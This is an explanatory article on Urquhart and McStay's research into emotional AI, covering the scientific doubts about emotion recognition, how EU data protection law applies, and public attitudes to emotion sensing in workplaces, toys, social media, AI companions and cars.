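# Lachlan Urquhart and Andrew McStay on regulating emotional AI and emotion recognition

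## What is emotional AI, and what do Urquhart and McStay say is wrong with it?

Emotional AI is software, usually connected to sensors, that reads human emotion through text, voice, images or signals from the body. The research field behind it, affective computing, dates from the 1990s. Companies now sell or test such systems for cars, toys, call centres, classrooms, shops, advertising screens and border checks. Some systems only measure emotion, while others also respond to it. Bakir, Laffer, McStay and colleagues (2024) describe these responses in *On manipulation by emotional AI* as simulated understanding.

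Lachlan Urquhart is a technology lawyer at the University of Edinburgh. Andrew McStay is professor of technology and society at Bangor University and directs its Emotional AI Lab. According to Tech Policy Press' profile *Andrew McStay*, he also chaired work on a 2026 technical standard for AI that emulates empathy. The two have worked together since 2019. They object that machines read feelings badly, and that the obvious way to make the readings more accurate is to collect more data about people, some of which European data protection law may not cover.

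### Three workshops and a larger project

The collaboration began with a grant from two British research councils, the Economic and Social Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Edinburgh Law School's *Emotional AI report launched by international team of investigators* (2019) names McStay as leader, with Urquhart, Vian Bakir of Bangor and Peter Mantello of Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Japan as co-investigators. The team held two workshops in Tokyo in July 2019 and a third in London that September. Nearly 30 people took part, from organisations including Nvidia, Privacy International and the Japanese Ministry of Defence.

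In *Report on Emotional AI, Japan & UK*, McStay writes that the team judged current methods and models of emotion questionable. Industry delegates wanted regulation and ethical guidance because these would give their businesses certainty. Both countries had many ethical concerns but emphasised different ones. The team concluded that designers should consider respect as well as privacy, and should go further than the law requires. More unusually, it wanted discussion of cities, which tends to focus on efficiency, to include their "metaphysical/spiritual" side. These findings came from invited specialists, so they show what worried those specialists but are weak evidence of how common the worries were.

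The larger project, Emotional AI in Cities, started in January 2020 with money from the Economic and Social Research Council and the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Bangor led the British side, with Edinburgh and Northumbria universities, and Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific led the Japanese side, with Meiji and Chuo. The project aimed to find out how people in both countries can best live with technologies that sense and interact with their feelings, and to share the answers with those who build, buy and regulate them. Mantello (2023), in *Emotional AI in Cities*, lists the sectors under study as commerce, security, health, education and public discourse, and says early fieldwork moved to Zoom because of the pandemic. Surveys and workshops with citizens came later.

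Records give different end dates for the project. Mantello's completion report for the Japanese side gives September 2023. *Emotional AI in Cities*, from the Edinburgh research institute Design Informatics, gives December 2023, and Bangor's catalogue entry for McStay and Urquhart's *In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (2022) gives 31 October 2024.

### From a face to a named emotion

According to the Emotional AI Lab's *What is emotional AI?*, emotion-sensing systems draw on wording and emojis, faces, the pitch and pace of a voice, eye movements, gestures, skin response, heart activity and breathing. In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) describes a general pattern in which a sensor supplies data, a machine-learning model classifies the data as a named emotional state, and someone uses the result to, for example, choose an advert or judge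 an insurance risk.

Pirc Musar's *Facial emotion recognition* divides the analysis of faces into three steps, in which software finds a face in the picture, detects its expression, and assigns that expression to an emotion. Convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to images, often do much of this, and recurrent networks can take the preceding moments into account. The first two steps are measurements that anyone can check against the video, for example by seeing whether the corners of a mouth went up, but the third is a claim about someone's mind, which the video can't confirm.

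Facial coding classifies facial movements and treats them as signs of particular emotions. Much of it relies on the theory of basic emotions, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen helped to establish in the early 1970s. The theory holds that a few emotions are universal and that each has a typical expression. If that is right, the third step involves little more than matching an expression to its emotion.

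Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for such a table in *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019). McStay quotes their conclusion that similar facial movements "variably express instances of more than one emotion category". He calls the underlying fault reverse inference, which means that the system takes an expression as proof of the emotion that might have produced it. Happy people may smile often, but people also smile out of politeness, nerves or embarrassment, and the more often they do, the weaker a smile is as evidence of happiness. A better camera would not fix this error, because it occurs when the system interprets the measurements.

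McStay accepts this criticism but not its harshest version. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, called facial coding pseudoscience and linked it to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. McStay finds that extreme, and points out that people who build these systems also recognise that a single label rarely captures a complicated feeling.

Seven years later, the review's conclusion still stands in the literature, and Inoshita (2026) takes the doubt further in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* The paper starts with the labels that models learn from. People shown the same expression disagree about what it means. Some of that disagreement fades as more people are asked, but some is permanent because the expression is ambiguous. Inoshita argues that nobody can estimate the permanent part well for a single case with a realistic number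 of labellers, so a system's high confidence is no evidence that it has identified what the expression meant. The argument is theoretical and includes no new test of faces. It also concerns what onlookers would say about an expression, which may differ from what the person felt.

Inoshita concedes that the same systems can detect real differences across a whole population. An advertiser who wants to know whether a crowd preferred one poster to another does not need to be right about any individual in it. The scientific objection, though correct, may not do much to deter that advertiser.

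### The remedy for inaccuracy

McStay and Urquhart (2019), in *This time with feeling?*, start from the failure of facial coding and ask how the industry will respond. Criticism of the method was already old, but they saw signs in scholarship and industry that confidence in basic emotions was weakening. Developers were turning to appraisal-based accounts, in which an emotion depends on how a person evaluates a situation. For example, a cancelled train infuriates a passenger going to a wedding but may please one going to the dentist. To tell these reactions apart, a machine needs data about the passenger's body, experience and surroundings as well as their face.

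So the fix may be more intrusive than the original problem. In *This time with feeling, the failure of facial coding and what next*, a short summary of the paper, McStay observes that many people had been quick to call facial coding pseudoscience, but few had thought about the industry's remedies. This is the most useful point in the argument, because a critic who objects only to inaccuracy has no objection left once the accuracy improves.

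The claim varies in strength. Urquhart and McStay describe the use of extra data as inevitable, and in his summary McStay calls more invasive practices likely. By 2020 he was using the word "potentially", which is easiest to defend because some kinds of context reveal much more than others. The paper deals with places outside the home, and in Horizon CDT's *Research Update Summer/Autumn 2019* (2019) Urquhart writes of emotional AI becoming a layer within the infrastructure of smart cities. An advertising screen on a station platform is a convenient example for testing the argument. It is also a realistic one, since McStay, in *Empathic media and advertising*, was already studying outdoor adverts that used facial coding in 2016.

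Suppose the first version of the screen reads only faces. It labels whoever stops in front of it, changes the advert if the label is negative, and deletes the image. It will mistake a grimace at the wind for dislike of the product. A second version also uses data on its location, the time and train disruptions, so it can discount frowns at ten past eight when the trains have just stopped running. Its labels should be more accurate, even though it collects no more information about any particular passenger.

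People behave differently beside a child, a friend or a manager, so a third version of the screen tracks who is standing with whom and infers how they are connected. This is more intrusive because it analyses relationships as well as faces, but the screen still need not keep data on anyone after they leave. A fourth version uses past behaviour. If one woman has frowned at every advert this week, it infers that this is how she normally looks in the morning. To do this, it must recognise her when she returns, for example by a stored template of her face or a signal from her phone, whereas the earlier versions don't need to tell her apart from everyone else.

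### What the GDPR covers

That difference matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. McStay explains these as information that someone can use to identify a person, or to single that person out from others and treat them differently. The woman on the platform is singled out once the screen can recognise her as the person who frowned yesterday, even if its operator never learns her name.

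Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data, which include data about health, religion and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. Under the GDPR, data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics are biometric only if they allow or confirm unique identification, so a measurement of a smile does not count if it could belong to anyone. Where Article 9 does apply, the condition most relevant to emotional AI is explicit consent, which would be hard to obtain from people passing a screen on a busy platform.

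Emotion is not on the list, and McStay notes that the GDPR never mentions it. Sears and Zard (2023), of Leiden University, argue that this leaves data about emotion without comprehensive protection, and that the ambiguity makes it hard for developers to comply with the law. The rules may also be stricter for some sensors than for others, even when they are used to infer the same emotion. A pulse can reveal something about a person's health, which is on the list, while a raised eyebrow is less likely to. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2012 that systems which collect information about emotional states or the body could reveal health information. Uguz (2025), in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, still reports that data about emotion are not always personal data in EU law, let alone special category data.

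Under these definitions, the four screens show that context does not always make people identifiable. Time and place do not identify anyone on a crowded platform, though they might at a rural station with one regular passenger. Company usually does not either. A personal history does, because it is useless unless the system can attach it to the right person. This is awkward for the 2019 argument, because a personal history is one of the most invasive additions and also the one most likely to make the law apply. Bodily signals may attract the law's stricter rules, while the cruder screen, which reads faces badly and does not store them, may fall outside the law.

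### Privacy when nobody is identified

McStay took up that case in the 2020 paper. Developers often say that their systems do not identify people. McStay accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what is left of privacy if it is true. Such readings are called soft biometrics, meaning bodily traits too common to identify anyone. Data about emotion can therefore be intimate and sensitive without legally counting as personal data.

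One of McStay's objections is that emotional AI can violate people's dignity. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey has observed that data protection law barely addresses an intrusive strip-search, whereas the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights plainly covers it. A strip-search is harmful whether or not the officer knows the person's name, and McStay thinks the same can be true when a machine examines a face for emotion. Gus Hosein of Privacy International made the point more bluntly in an interview for the paper: "it is still taking something from me".

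The other answer is that privacy can belong to a group. McStay uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's image of a sardine that thinks the net is meant for it, when the net is meant for the whole shoal. Commuters who use the same line every day could become a group with a known emotional profile, and advertisers could treat them differently from commuters elsewhere without anyone identifying a single passenger. This fits well with Inoshita's concession about populations. It is less clear who speaks for the group. McStay follows the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who suggests making an educated guess at what the group would want if it could meet. But in McStay's 2015 survey, about half of UK respondents rejected emotion capture altogether, while nearly a third accepted it if it was anonymous, so a guess based on either view would misrepresent the people who held the other.

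The paper's main evidence is 108 interviews from 2015 to 2017, 33 of which dealt with emotion sensing that does not identify people. Of those 33, 21 were with industry, six with privacy organisations and six with people in law and regulation. McStay expected conflict but found what the paper calls a weak consensus. Firms said they favoured opt-in consent, and privacy campaigners did not reject the technology outright, provided people had real control over it. Advertising and retail were the exceptions. The emotion analytics firm Realeyes, for example, saw no problem in tracking the emotional states of shoppers at Mothercare, a chain for expectant mothers and children.

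This agreement does not count for much, for a reason McStay acknowledges. Companies feared a public backlash and needed to reassure customers, so their concern for privacy was partly commercial and might fade when the fear did. McStay concluded that legislators should act while the concern lasted, and should regulate data about groups as well as data that identify individuals.

McStay suggests, as one option, that member states could protect people from soft biometrics under Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets them add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. This option appears unworkable because the GDPR defines biometric data as data that allows unique identification, which soft biometrics do not. A national rule under that article would therefore miss the systems that prompted the paper, unless it covered them as health data. Covering them would probably require new law.

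### Can processing on the device solve the problem?

Engineers answer much of this by saying that if the sensor's own computer does the analysis and keeps nothing, there is no database of feelings to sell, leak or search. Car makers say something similar about the cameras inside their cars. One app developer told McStay that sending emotional data to the cloud creates an "after-market of emotions", and preferred to process it locally for that reason. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, also stressed that a device's owner should control whether its data go to the cloud.

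This reply is partly right for the platform screen. A device that really does forget can't keep the personal histories used in the fourth version, which prevents the most obvious kind of singling out. Designers can therefore refuse the trade that McStay and Urquhart describe, but without those histories the system will be wrong more often.

Local processing gives a passer-by no control over an advertising screen, because the advertiser owns it. Gillula and the developer were both thinking of phones, which belong to the person whose feelings are at stake. Local processing also raises a legal problem. The GDPR counts collecting data as processing, and a clear picture of a face can identify someone even if it exists for a fraction of a second. There is a fair argument that the law covers that moment, although not the anonymous tally kept afterwards. If so, the developers' claim that McStay took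 at face value is weaker than it sounds. Either way, the harm to dignity remains, because the screen has still scanned a stranger's face and acted on a guess about their emotions.

### Police cameras

The assumption that nobody wants to identify the person does not hold when police use emotional AI. The 2019 workshops had already identified policing, which has a long history of profiling bodies, as a likely next focus for the technology. Urquhart and Diana Miranda's *Policing faces* (2021) covers the present and future of what they call intelligent facial surveillance. Edinburgh Law School lists the paper among the outputs of the *Emotional AI in Cities* project.

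Facial recognition tries to establish who someone is, and emotion recognition tries to establish their emotional state. A camera that does both links the inferred emotion to a name. The EU's data protection authorities pointed out in a 2012 opinion that even soft traits can help identify people by improving the performance of other identification systems. The law also differs for police, because a separate EU directive, not the GDPR, governs how they handle personal data when they investigate or prevent crime.

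Lena Podoletz, a colleague on the project, went further in *We have to talk about Emotional AI and crime* (2022). Podoletz argues that emotion recognition lets police predict what people feel and intend as well as watch what they do, and that this could lead to a highly regulated, control-oriented society. The scientific objection also matters more in policing than on the platform, because an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the reading of that one face to be right, while averages over a crowd may be good enough for an advertiser.

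## What does the public think of emotion sensing at work, in toys and on social media?

The Emotional AI in Cities team ran ten focus groups in August 2021 and a national survey the following summer to hear from people with no professional stake in emotional AI. People in Britain disliked much of what the team described. They often objected to what a manager or a company would do with a reading of their emotions, and making the technology more accurate would not address those objections.

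### Ten groups and a story

It is hard to ask people about products that few of them have encountered, so the team used design fiction, a research method in which a story about an imagined product prompts discussion of a technology. *Attitudes towards emotional artificial intelligence use* (Laffer, 2022) describes the story, which follows one person through a day with seven uses of emotional AI: a smart assistant at home, a sensor at a bus station, a social media feed, a music service, a tool that monitors sales calls, a toy and a hire car. In most settings, participants heard a neutral description and made a choice, such as whether to accept the system's recommendation. The moderator then showed them a good outcome and a bad one, and asked about benefits and harms.

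The groups met on Zoom for up to two hours and had 46 members in all. Six groups were based on age, with 13 people aged 65 or over and 12 aged 18 to 34, because earlier British studies had found older adults much less comfortable with the technology. Two more had ten people who identified as disabled, and the last two had 11 members of ethnic minorities. Laffer explains that developers have tended to ignore such people, and that technology has sometimes added to discrimination against them.

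This recruitment method suits a search for the widest range of views, but it can't be used to measure how common any view is. It also included no age group for people aged 35 to 64, who could take part only through the other four groups. That is unfortunate for discussions of work and toys, since many employees and parents of young children are that age.

People are less likely to be frightened into an answer when a story pairs a good outcome with a bad one, though a moderator can still steer them. In one discussion of social media, the moderator asked whether profiling people's emotions as well as their likes would "make it worse". The next question, on whether more accurate targeting would be a benefit or a worry, was more balanced.

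### The call centre

In the work scenario, a manager emails call-centre staff about a new system from AffecTech, a fictional company. The system uses the employee's voice and other bodily data to monitor sales calls, gives instant feedback, and keeps records that managers can use in staff evaluations. Two colleagues who have already tried it give opposite opinions. Urquhart, Laffer and Miranda (2022), in *Working with Affective Computing*, found that most participants were ambivalent or negative.

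Some people did see emotion sensing at work as a useful training tool that could show staff where to improve. Paul, from one of the younger groups, thought it would end favouritism because it would judge everyone by the same standard. Yasmine said she would find it easier to question a machine's assessment than a supervisor's, because she would not seem to be undermining anyone's authority. Older people were usually more wary, but they were the most positive about help with difficult calls, drawing on their own experience as customers.

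The fears were mostly about management. Linda imagined alerts popping up all day and someone losing their job over them. Phillip could imagine the system replacing appraisals, to the point where an employer sacked someone by email without a conversation. Tom wanted a "no detriment policy", so that employers could use the system only to help staff. Others thought that employees would take its installation as a sign that their bosses didn't trust them. Several pointed out that employers already monitor staff closely. For some this made emotion sensing seem a small extra step, but others thought it made things worse.

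Participants also doubted that the system would work. Emily said it might classify a dry joke as rude even when the joke was exactly right for the customer. A machine that made this mistake every time would be consistent but not fair, so it would not give Paul the impartial judgement he hoped for. Patrick feared that the system would favour one group of people over another, and that employers would end up with staff who had no personality and merely fitted the machine's criteria.

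The disabled participants expressed the strongest worries about mental health. Penny said that people with anxiety, depression or panic attacks can do the job perfectly well, but that constant monitoring would put them under more stress. Better accuracy would not solve this, because the monitoring itself causes the stress. Accuracy could even do harm if the system correctly detected an employee's anxiety and a manager treated it as poor performance. Only ten disabled people took part, which is too few to estimate how widespread the worry is, but the finding is a good reason to ask many more.

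When members of a group disagreed, women seemed more critical than men. Urquhart and his colleagues are cautious about this finding because they had not separated the groups by gender, and other differences, such as politics or ethnicity, might explain it.

### Students in Japan

The Japanese side of the project studied attitudes to AI at work with a much larger sample. Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *My Boss the Computer*, surveyed 1,015 students at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in the second half of 2020, recruiting them through 14 online classes and a Facebook group. They describe the study as part of Emotional AI in Cities. The students came from 48 countries, so the study is a poor guide to the views of the Japanese public. Most of the students were also thinking about jobs they did not yet have.

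The headline result is that 52% of the students were concerned about being managed by AI. This is based on a score that averages each student's answers to three questions, which covered whether managers should use "AI/smart algorithms" to measure performance, whether managers should use them to screen applicants, and whether the student worried about autonomy at work. None of these questions mentions emotion. The results table labels the 52% "negative to average", so some of them may have been lukewarm.

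Students who felt familiar with AI were more positive, as were business students and those from richer households. About 56% of men were in the more positive group, compared with 42% of women, which is consistent with what the British focus groups suggested. But the men were also more likely to study business and to feel familiar with AI. After Mantello and colleagues adjusted for such differences, men scored only about 0.09 points higher (standard deviation 0.06) on a five-point scale.

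The paper also reports that 64% of Japanese students were trusting, whereas 75% of Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. The sample had 37 Europeans and North Americans, far too few to support a comparison between Japan and Britain.

### Toys

When a parent buys a toy that senses emotion, the data it collects comes from the child. McStay studied this with Gilad Rosner of the Internet of Things Privacy Forum before the focus groups took place. In *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (2021), they use the word "emotoy" for a toy that responds to emotion it infers from a child's voice or face. Few emotoys existed at the time. A similar product was Cozmo, a small home robot from 2016 that recognised faces, responded to six basic emotions and smashed its forklift into the ground when it failed at a task.

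McStay and Rosner interviewed 13 specialists in Britain, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States, from fields including child health, law and the emotion-sensing industry. The main theme was what the paper calls generational unfairness. Adults are collecting data about children, who have little say in it and may live with the consequences for decades. Josh Golin of the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood accepted that a device might help calm a child in the short term, but objected to a lasting profile that labelled the child "prone to tantrums".

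Jag Minhas, of the emotion-sensing company Sensing-Feeling, noted that adults can switch a device off or dispute its short list of emotions, but a small child can't. He expected reliable readings to need several kinds of data, the same trade-off that McStay and Urquhart described in 2019. He said his company would probably avoid products meant mainly for children.

Parents may be easy to exploit too. Pamela Pavliscak, a designer with misgivings about many uses of emotional AI, admitted that such products would have appealed to her when she was short of sleep. None of the 13 supported emotoys without reservation, but some could imagine good uses. Eva Lievens, an expert in European child law, suggested that the toys might comfort lonely children in hospital.

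In February 2020 McStay and Rosner also surveyed 1,000 British parents. Asked about internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions, 48% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Parents were more accepting of a wearable device that reported the child's emotions to them, with 43% comfortable and 37% uncomfortable. While 43% thought the device would help with their parenting, 42% would not know what to do with the information, 59% found it intrusive and 80% worried about who could see the data. McStay and Rosner attribute these mixed responses to parents' wish to do the right thing in a confusing situation. Parents may also mind surveillance less when they do it themselves, as the question about toys did not specify who would receive the data.

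The paper's most practical recommendation is a notice on the box telling parents what data a toy collects before they buy it. Thirty percent of parents ranked packaging first among seven ways to inform them, well ahead of any other. Golin expected toymakers to resist because a blunt warning would hurt sales, but that is probably the best argument for the notice, since it suggests parents would act on the information.

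The focus groups later considered an AffecTech toy dinosaur whose box promised 99 roars, grunts, coos and head postures in response to a child's emotions. The toy also offered parenting advice and product recommendations. According to *On manipulation by emotional AI*, some participants thought children would love it or that it could help busy parents. Ron suspected that it would notice when a child was struggling with reading so that the company could sell the parent something to help. Linda thought that reports of what a child lacked would make people feel like bad parents, and Ruby, who had already managed for nine years, did not want advice from a toy.

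### From 46 people to 2,068

The team used these discussions to write a survey, which a polling company gave to a demographically representative sample of 2,068 UK adults between 29 June and 1 July 2022. *Emotional AI Survey, UK* (McStay, Bakir and colleagues, 2023) describes 38 questions about ten uses of the technology, including toys, policing, private security, schools, employment, cars and care homes. Most of the ten uses made a majority of adults uncomfortable.

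Toys were an exception. Asked about a toy that interprets emotion in a child's voice, 38% of respondents were comfortable, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% did not know. But 68% were concerned about where the data would go, and 63% about what the toy might say to a child or advise them to do.

The wording makes these figures harder to interpret than they look. People could register comfort only by agreeing that the toy sounded like fun and that they wished they had owned one, so someone who merely had no objection might not have agreed. The statement about data was leading, because it gave the example of advertisers trying to sell the child more toys. People also tend to agree with survey statements whatever the subject. The researchers concede that the toy statements combined too many things.

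Even so, the concern about data is probably real, because 80% of parents in 2020 agreed with a plainer statement, about a wearable, that didn't mention advertisers. The comfort figures can't be checked in the same way. Discomfort with toys was 48% among parents in 2020 and 34% among all adults in 2022, but the two groups answered different questions, so the lower figure isn't evidence that opposition softened.

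Answers differed most by age, and older adults were generally more concerned. One exception was the advice a toy might give, which worried most of the youngest and oldest adults but a smaller share of people aged 45 to 54.

### Social media and two kinds of manipulation

In the social media scenario, a friend shares a video of dancing polar bears featuring the broadcaster David Attenborough, and participants choose a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The moderator discusses the fact that the video is a deepfake (a realistic fabrication made with AI) only after they choose. In the good outcome, Facebook directs the user to a page that corrects false claims about polar bears and climate change. In the bad outcome, the user's feed fills with conspiracy theories, including one that links Covid vaccines to the 5G phone network.

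Some people enjoyed the bears or liked relevant adverts, but the conversation often turned to manipulation. The moderators had not planned to ask about it, and it came up in every type of group, which makes the finding more convincing. Alice described an aunt, a nurse, who had refused the Covid vaccine after reading about it on Facebook. Joanne knew a very anxious person who kept sharing conspiracy material despite knowing some of it was fake. Carol had caught herself repeating something she had read without thinking about it.

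*On manipulation by emotional AI* defines manipulation as undermining autonomy, which it describes as the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. One kind of manipulation covertly uses emotion profiling to exploit people's weaknesses, as Ron feared the toy company would. The other uses profiling in ways that damage people's capacity for rational thought and action. Participants raised covert exploitation in both settings, but described damage to reasoning only on social media.

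The distinction is useful because the two call for different remedies. A parent whose anxiety a company has exploited can still think clearly and may stop buying once someone exposes the trick, but exposing it would help a person whose ability to reason has been impaired less.

The evidence for damaged reasoning is weak, though. Carol noticed what she was doing, so her judgement had only lapsed. Alice's aunt may have reasoned normally from false information, which would make her a victim of deception, a much more familiar form of manipulation. Joanne's acquaintance is the closest to an example of damaged reasoning, but Joanne was guessing at someone else's state of mind. None of them could know whether emotion profiling had caused anyone to see the material.

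The survey does not fill this gap. Only 19% of adults were comfortable with using deepfakes and bots to promote political and social causes, while 59% were uncomfortable, the worst result for any of the ten uses. Nearly three quarters thought these tools would make it harder to tell what was real or truly popular. But the question described "emotionally powerful but false messages" and computer programs posing as people, not systems that measure emotion, and someone could reject fake videos of politicians without having a view on emotion sensing. The researchers accept that their phrase "digital manipulation tools" may have sounded more negative than they intended, and it very likely did.

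There is much more evidence that companies and campaigns try to exploit emotion than that they succeed. The paper calls the question of whether emotional AI actually manipulates people largely unresolved. Researchers had hardly studied manipulation through biometric sensing. They knew more about social media, thanks partly to experiments run with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 US election. Changing people's feeds for three months had large effects on what they did online, but no measurable effect on their polarisation or their belief in false claims. Those experiments took place late in the campaign and could not capture slower effects on a whole society.

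The paper still recommends that regulators put protection ahead of innovation where profiling covertly exploits people's weaknesses. Public worry alone would be a weak basis for that recommendation. The case is stronger for toys, because a company that uses a child's stutter to sell things to a parent has behaved badly even if the parent buys nothing.

The paper gives reasons to doubt the usual remedies for damage to reasoning. Teaching people to spot false information can also make them doubt true information, and users learn to ignore warnings on posts. The paper suggests that regulators look instead at the emotion profiling that helps false information spread, though it acknowledges that this would threaten the largest platforms' business model.

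### AI companions

Most of this research asked for opinions about imagined products, but millions of people already have access to AI companions, which are chatbots used for conversation, advice or emotional support. McStay and Bakir asked 2,073 UK adults 22 questions in December 2024 for *UK National Survey on Attitudes to AI Companions* (2025).

*The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (2025) reports that people saw benefits for education, convenience, entertainment and easing loneliness, but had significant concerns about emotional dependency, deception and risks to children. Most favoured regulation. The threshold in the title concerns humanlike design, which people found harder to accept when it could leave users unsure whether the system had agency or emotional depth. As in 2022, younger adults were more open to the technology.

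Teenagers who use AI companions are less troubled by the technology. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 users aged 13 to 18. Of these, 52% had confided in a companion about something important or serious at least once, and 53% had moderate to complete trust in its information and advice. Most (56%) believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% disagreed that they can feel. About a quarter (26%) thought AI was helping them make more friends, and 7% thought it was replacing some of their friendships.

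The sample contains only users, but *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that just 270 of the 1,279 teenagers screened did not use a companion, which puts usage at about 79%. This figure relies on a broad idea of companionship. Most users (78%) named ChatGPT as their companion, and the most common reason for using one was to get advice, so some of these conversations may have been quite ordinary. Romance and sex were the least common reasons, at around 5%. McStay therefore thinks the UK government's plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, announced in June 2026, misjudges the problem.

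In 2022, 63% of adults worried about what a talking toy might say to a child. In 2025, about half of these teenagers had confided in a chatbot. The surveys covered different people, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind, but opinions about an imagined product may be a poor guide to what people do with a real one. Teenagers can also choose what to tell a chatbot, while the call-centre staff in the story could not turn off the system monitoring them.

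## Should emotion sensing in cars be regulated as high-risk AI?

EU law helps create a market for emotional AI in cars, which it doesn't do for most other uses. New cars must check whether drivers are drowsy or distracted, and a camera that watches a driver's eyes can also read the rest of the face. In *New paper*, a short note from 2022, McStay calls this "policy investment". The study it introduces, *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, argues that emotional AI in cars should count as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The study appeared while the Act was still a draft, which treated cars differently from most other products.

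### Tired, distracted or angry

In-cabin sensing uses cameras and other sensors inside a car to monitor the driver and passengers. A camera can track someone's gaze, detect a phone in their hand and detect which seats are occupied. Microphones pick up voices, and sensors in the steering wheel or seat can measure pulse and breathing.

Companies use these signals to judge both a driver's alertness and a driver's emotions. Closed eyes, or eyes pointed at the radio, are fairly direct signs of fatigue or inattention, but a claim that the driver was angry has all the problems of facial coding. McStay and Urquhart similarly say that fatigue and sleepiness can arguably be detected more reliably than emotion or intention.

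Industry material tends to blur this line. In *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, Doerfler and Stark (2024) examined patents and marketing from two leading suppliers, Cerence and Affectiva (now owned by the eye-tracking company Smart Eye). One Affectiva patent describes inferring states ranging from drowsiness to "antisocial behaviour" from signals that include smiles, brow furrows, grunts and sighs. Doerfler and Stark argue that both companies defend emotion recognition with potentially spurious claims about accuracy, and with appeals to safety, personalisation and productivity. However, the companies' products may do much less than their patents describe.

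### What new cars must have

Under its Vision Zero policy, the EU aims to end road deaths by 2050. The European Commission estimates that fatigue causes 10 to 25% of crashes in Europe, and its *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* puts the figure for distraction at 10 to 30%. These ranges are wide and don't show how many crashes a warning would prevent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), often called the Vehicle Safety Regulation, requires warnings for both drowsiness and distraction. Under technical rules from the European Commission (2021), the drowsiness system monitors the vehicle's behaviour, so it can work without observing the driver. The distraction system must detect whether the driver is watching the traffic, which usually requires a camera. According to Seeing Machines, which sells this equipment,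 drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. The regulation's original timetable set each date two years later for distraction warnings, so they became compulsory for all new cars in July 2026.

Euro NCAP, which awards cars safety stars, adds commercial pressure to install driver monitoring. McStay and Urquhart report that since 2020 a car has needed it to earn five stars. Manufacturers can still sell cars with fewer stars, whereas the warnings are compulsory.

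The regulation does not require any car to recognise anger or joy. It only requires manufacturers to make it easy to install a device that stops the car from starting until the driver passes an alcohol breath test, whereas McStay and Urquhart's study suggests that the test itself is mandatory.

### Thirteen interviews

McStay and Urquhart interviewed 13 experts for about an hour each between March and July 2020. The experts included specialists in privacy, insurance and vehicle design, an EU policy-maker and the heads of two emotion-sensing companies. Five were helping to develop a technical standard on machines that imitate empathy. None represented a carmaker. The researchers sorted the transcripts separately, then agreed on five themes: safety, data flow, context, trust and governance.

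The interviewees disagreed about safety. Seth Grimes, a technology consultant, thought that detecting anger or drowsiness to prevent accidents was "dumb", a product in search of a market. Gary Burnett, an academic who studies how people use vehicles, saw a serious use for sensing the driver's state in some partly automated cars, which let the driver do other things but hand back control when they meet a problem. Such a car needs to detect whether its driver is ready to drive, and might pull over if the driver is panicking. This is the best safety argument for sensing more than fatigue, though it applies only to cars that can drive themselves some of the time. Burnett also warned that a system designed to improve a driver's mood could distract them.

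The context theme covered accuracy and bias. Karen Bennet, who develops AI systems, said that emotion recognition from faces had low accuracy. She would have loved to see it banned until it improved, but she thought the technology would keep advancing anyway and preferred to measure how well it worked. Grimes suggested looking at changes in a person's readings instead of their absolute values. The car would then need to keep a record of each person, as the advertising screen does of commuters.

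The study began as an attempt to trace where companies get the data they use to train these systems. It became partly a study of secrecy, because every interviewee with direct knowledge of the car industry said companies guard their data closely. Gawain Morrison, founder of the emotion-sensing company Sensum, called it a "paranoid industry". Burnett thought manufacturers' reluctance to share data with outsiders might protect drivers' privacy by accident, but he still expected them to use the data themselves for marketing and product development.

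### "Sensing not storage"

The industry usually answers privacy worries by saying that cars sense things about people but do not store that information. Richard Schram of Euro NCAP gave a similar assurance at an industry webinar. Article 6 of the Vehicle Safety Regulation supports this assurance for the compulsory warnings, because it requires those systems to delete their data immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties.

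McStay and Urquhart object that deleting sensor data may not remove all evidence of a driver's state. Suppose a car detects from a driver's face and heart rate that she is getting tired. It plays something upbeat, cools the cabin and deletes the readings. The music service may still have a record of the sudden change in recommendations, and the car may have a record of the drop in temperature. Someone who saw both records could guess that she had been tired.

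This is a good objection to cars that use the same readings for safety and comfort. A manufacturer could avoid it by isolating the safety system, but would then lose the personalised features it hopes to sell. Morrison pointed out that carmakers have invested heavily in sensors and need a return.

Governments may want records too. Under the EU's road safety plan, member states should be able to use in-vehicle data to determine who was liable for an accident. Morrison imagined a tired driver who ignored the car's warning and crashed. A record of the warning would count against that driver, and a record showing that the car gave no warning might help another driver. These records could not exist if the car really kept no data.

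Consent is unlikely to resolve the issue. Many people drive cars they have borrowed, leased or bought second-hand. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also says sellers must not bundle consent with the contract for a car. In-cabin sensing works in the background, so people may not notice what they are revealing.

### What insurers could learn

Duncan Minty, the insurance specialist, explained that insurers have long priced policies for groups of perhaps 10,000 similar people. They only need to be reasonably accurate, because errors about individuals matter little if the whole portfolio performs well. Rejecting someone's claim based on emotional data would require much better evidence. Anonymising the data removes less of the risk than it seems to, since an insurer can still charge a driver more for resembling other people.

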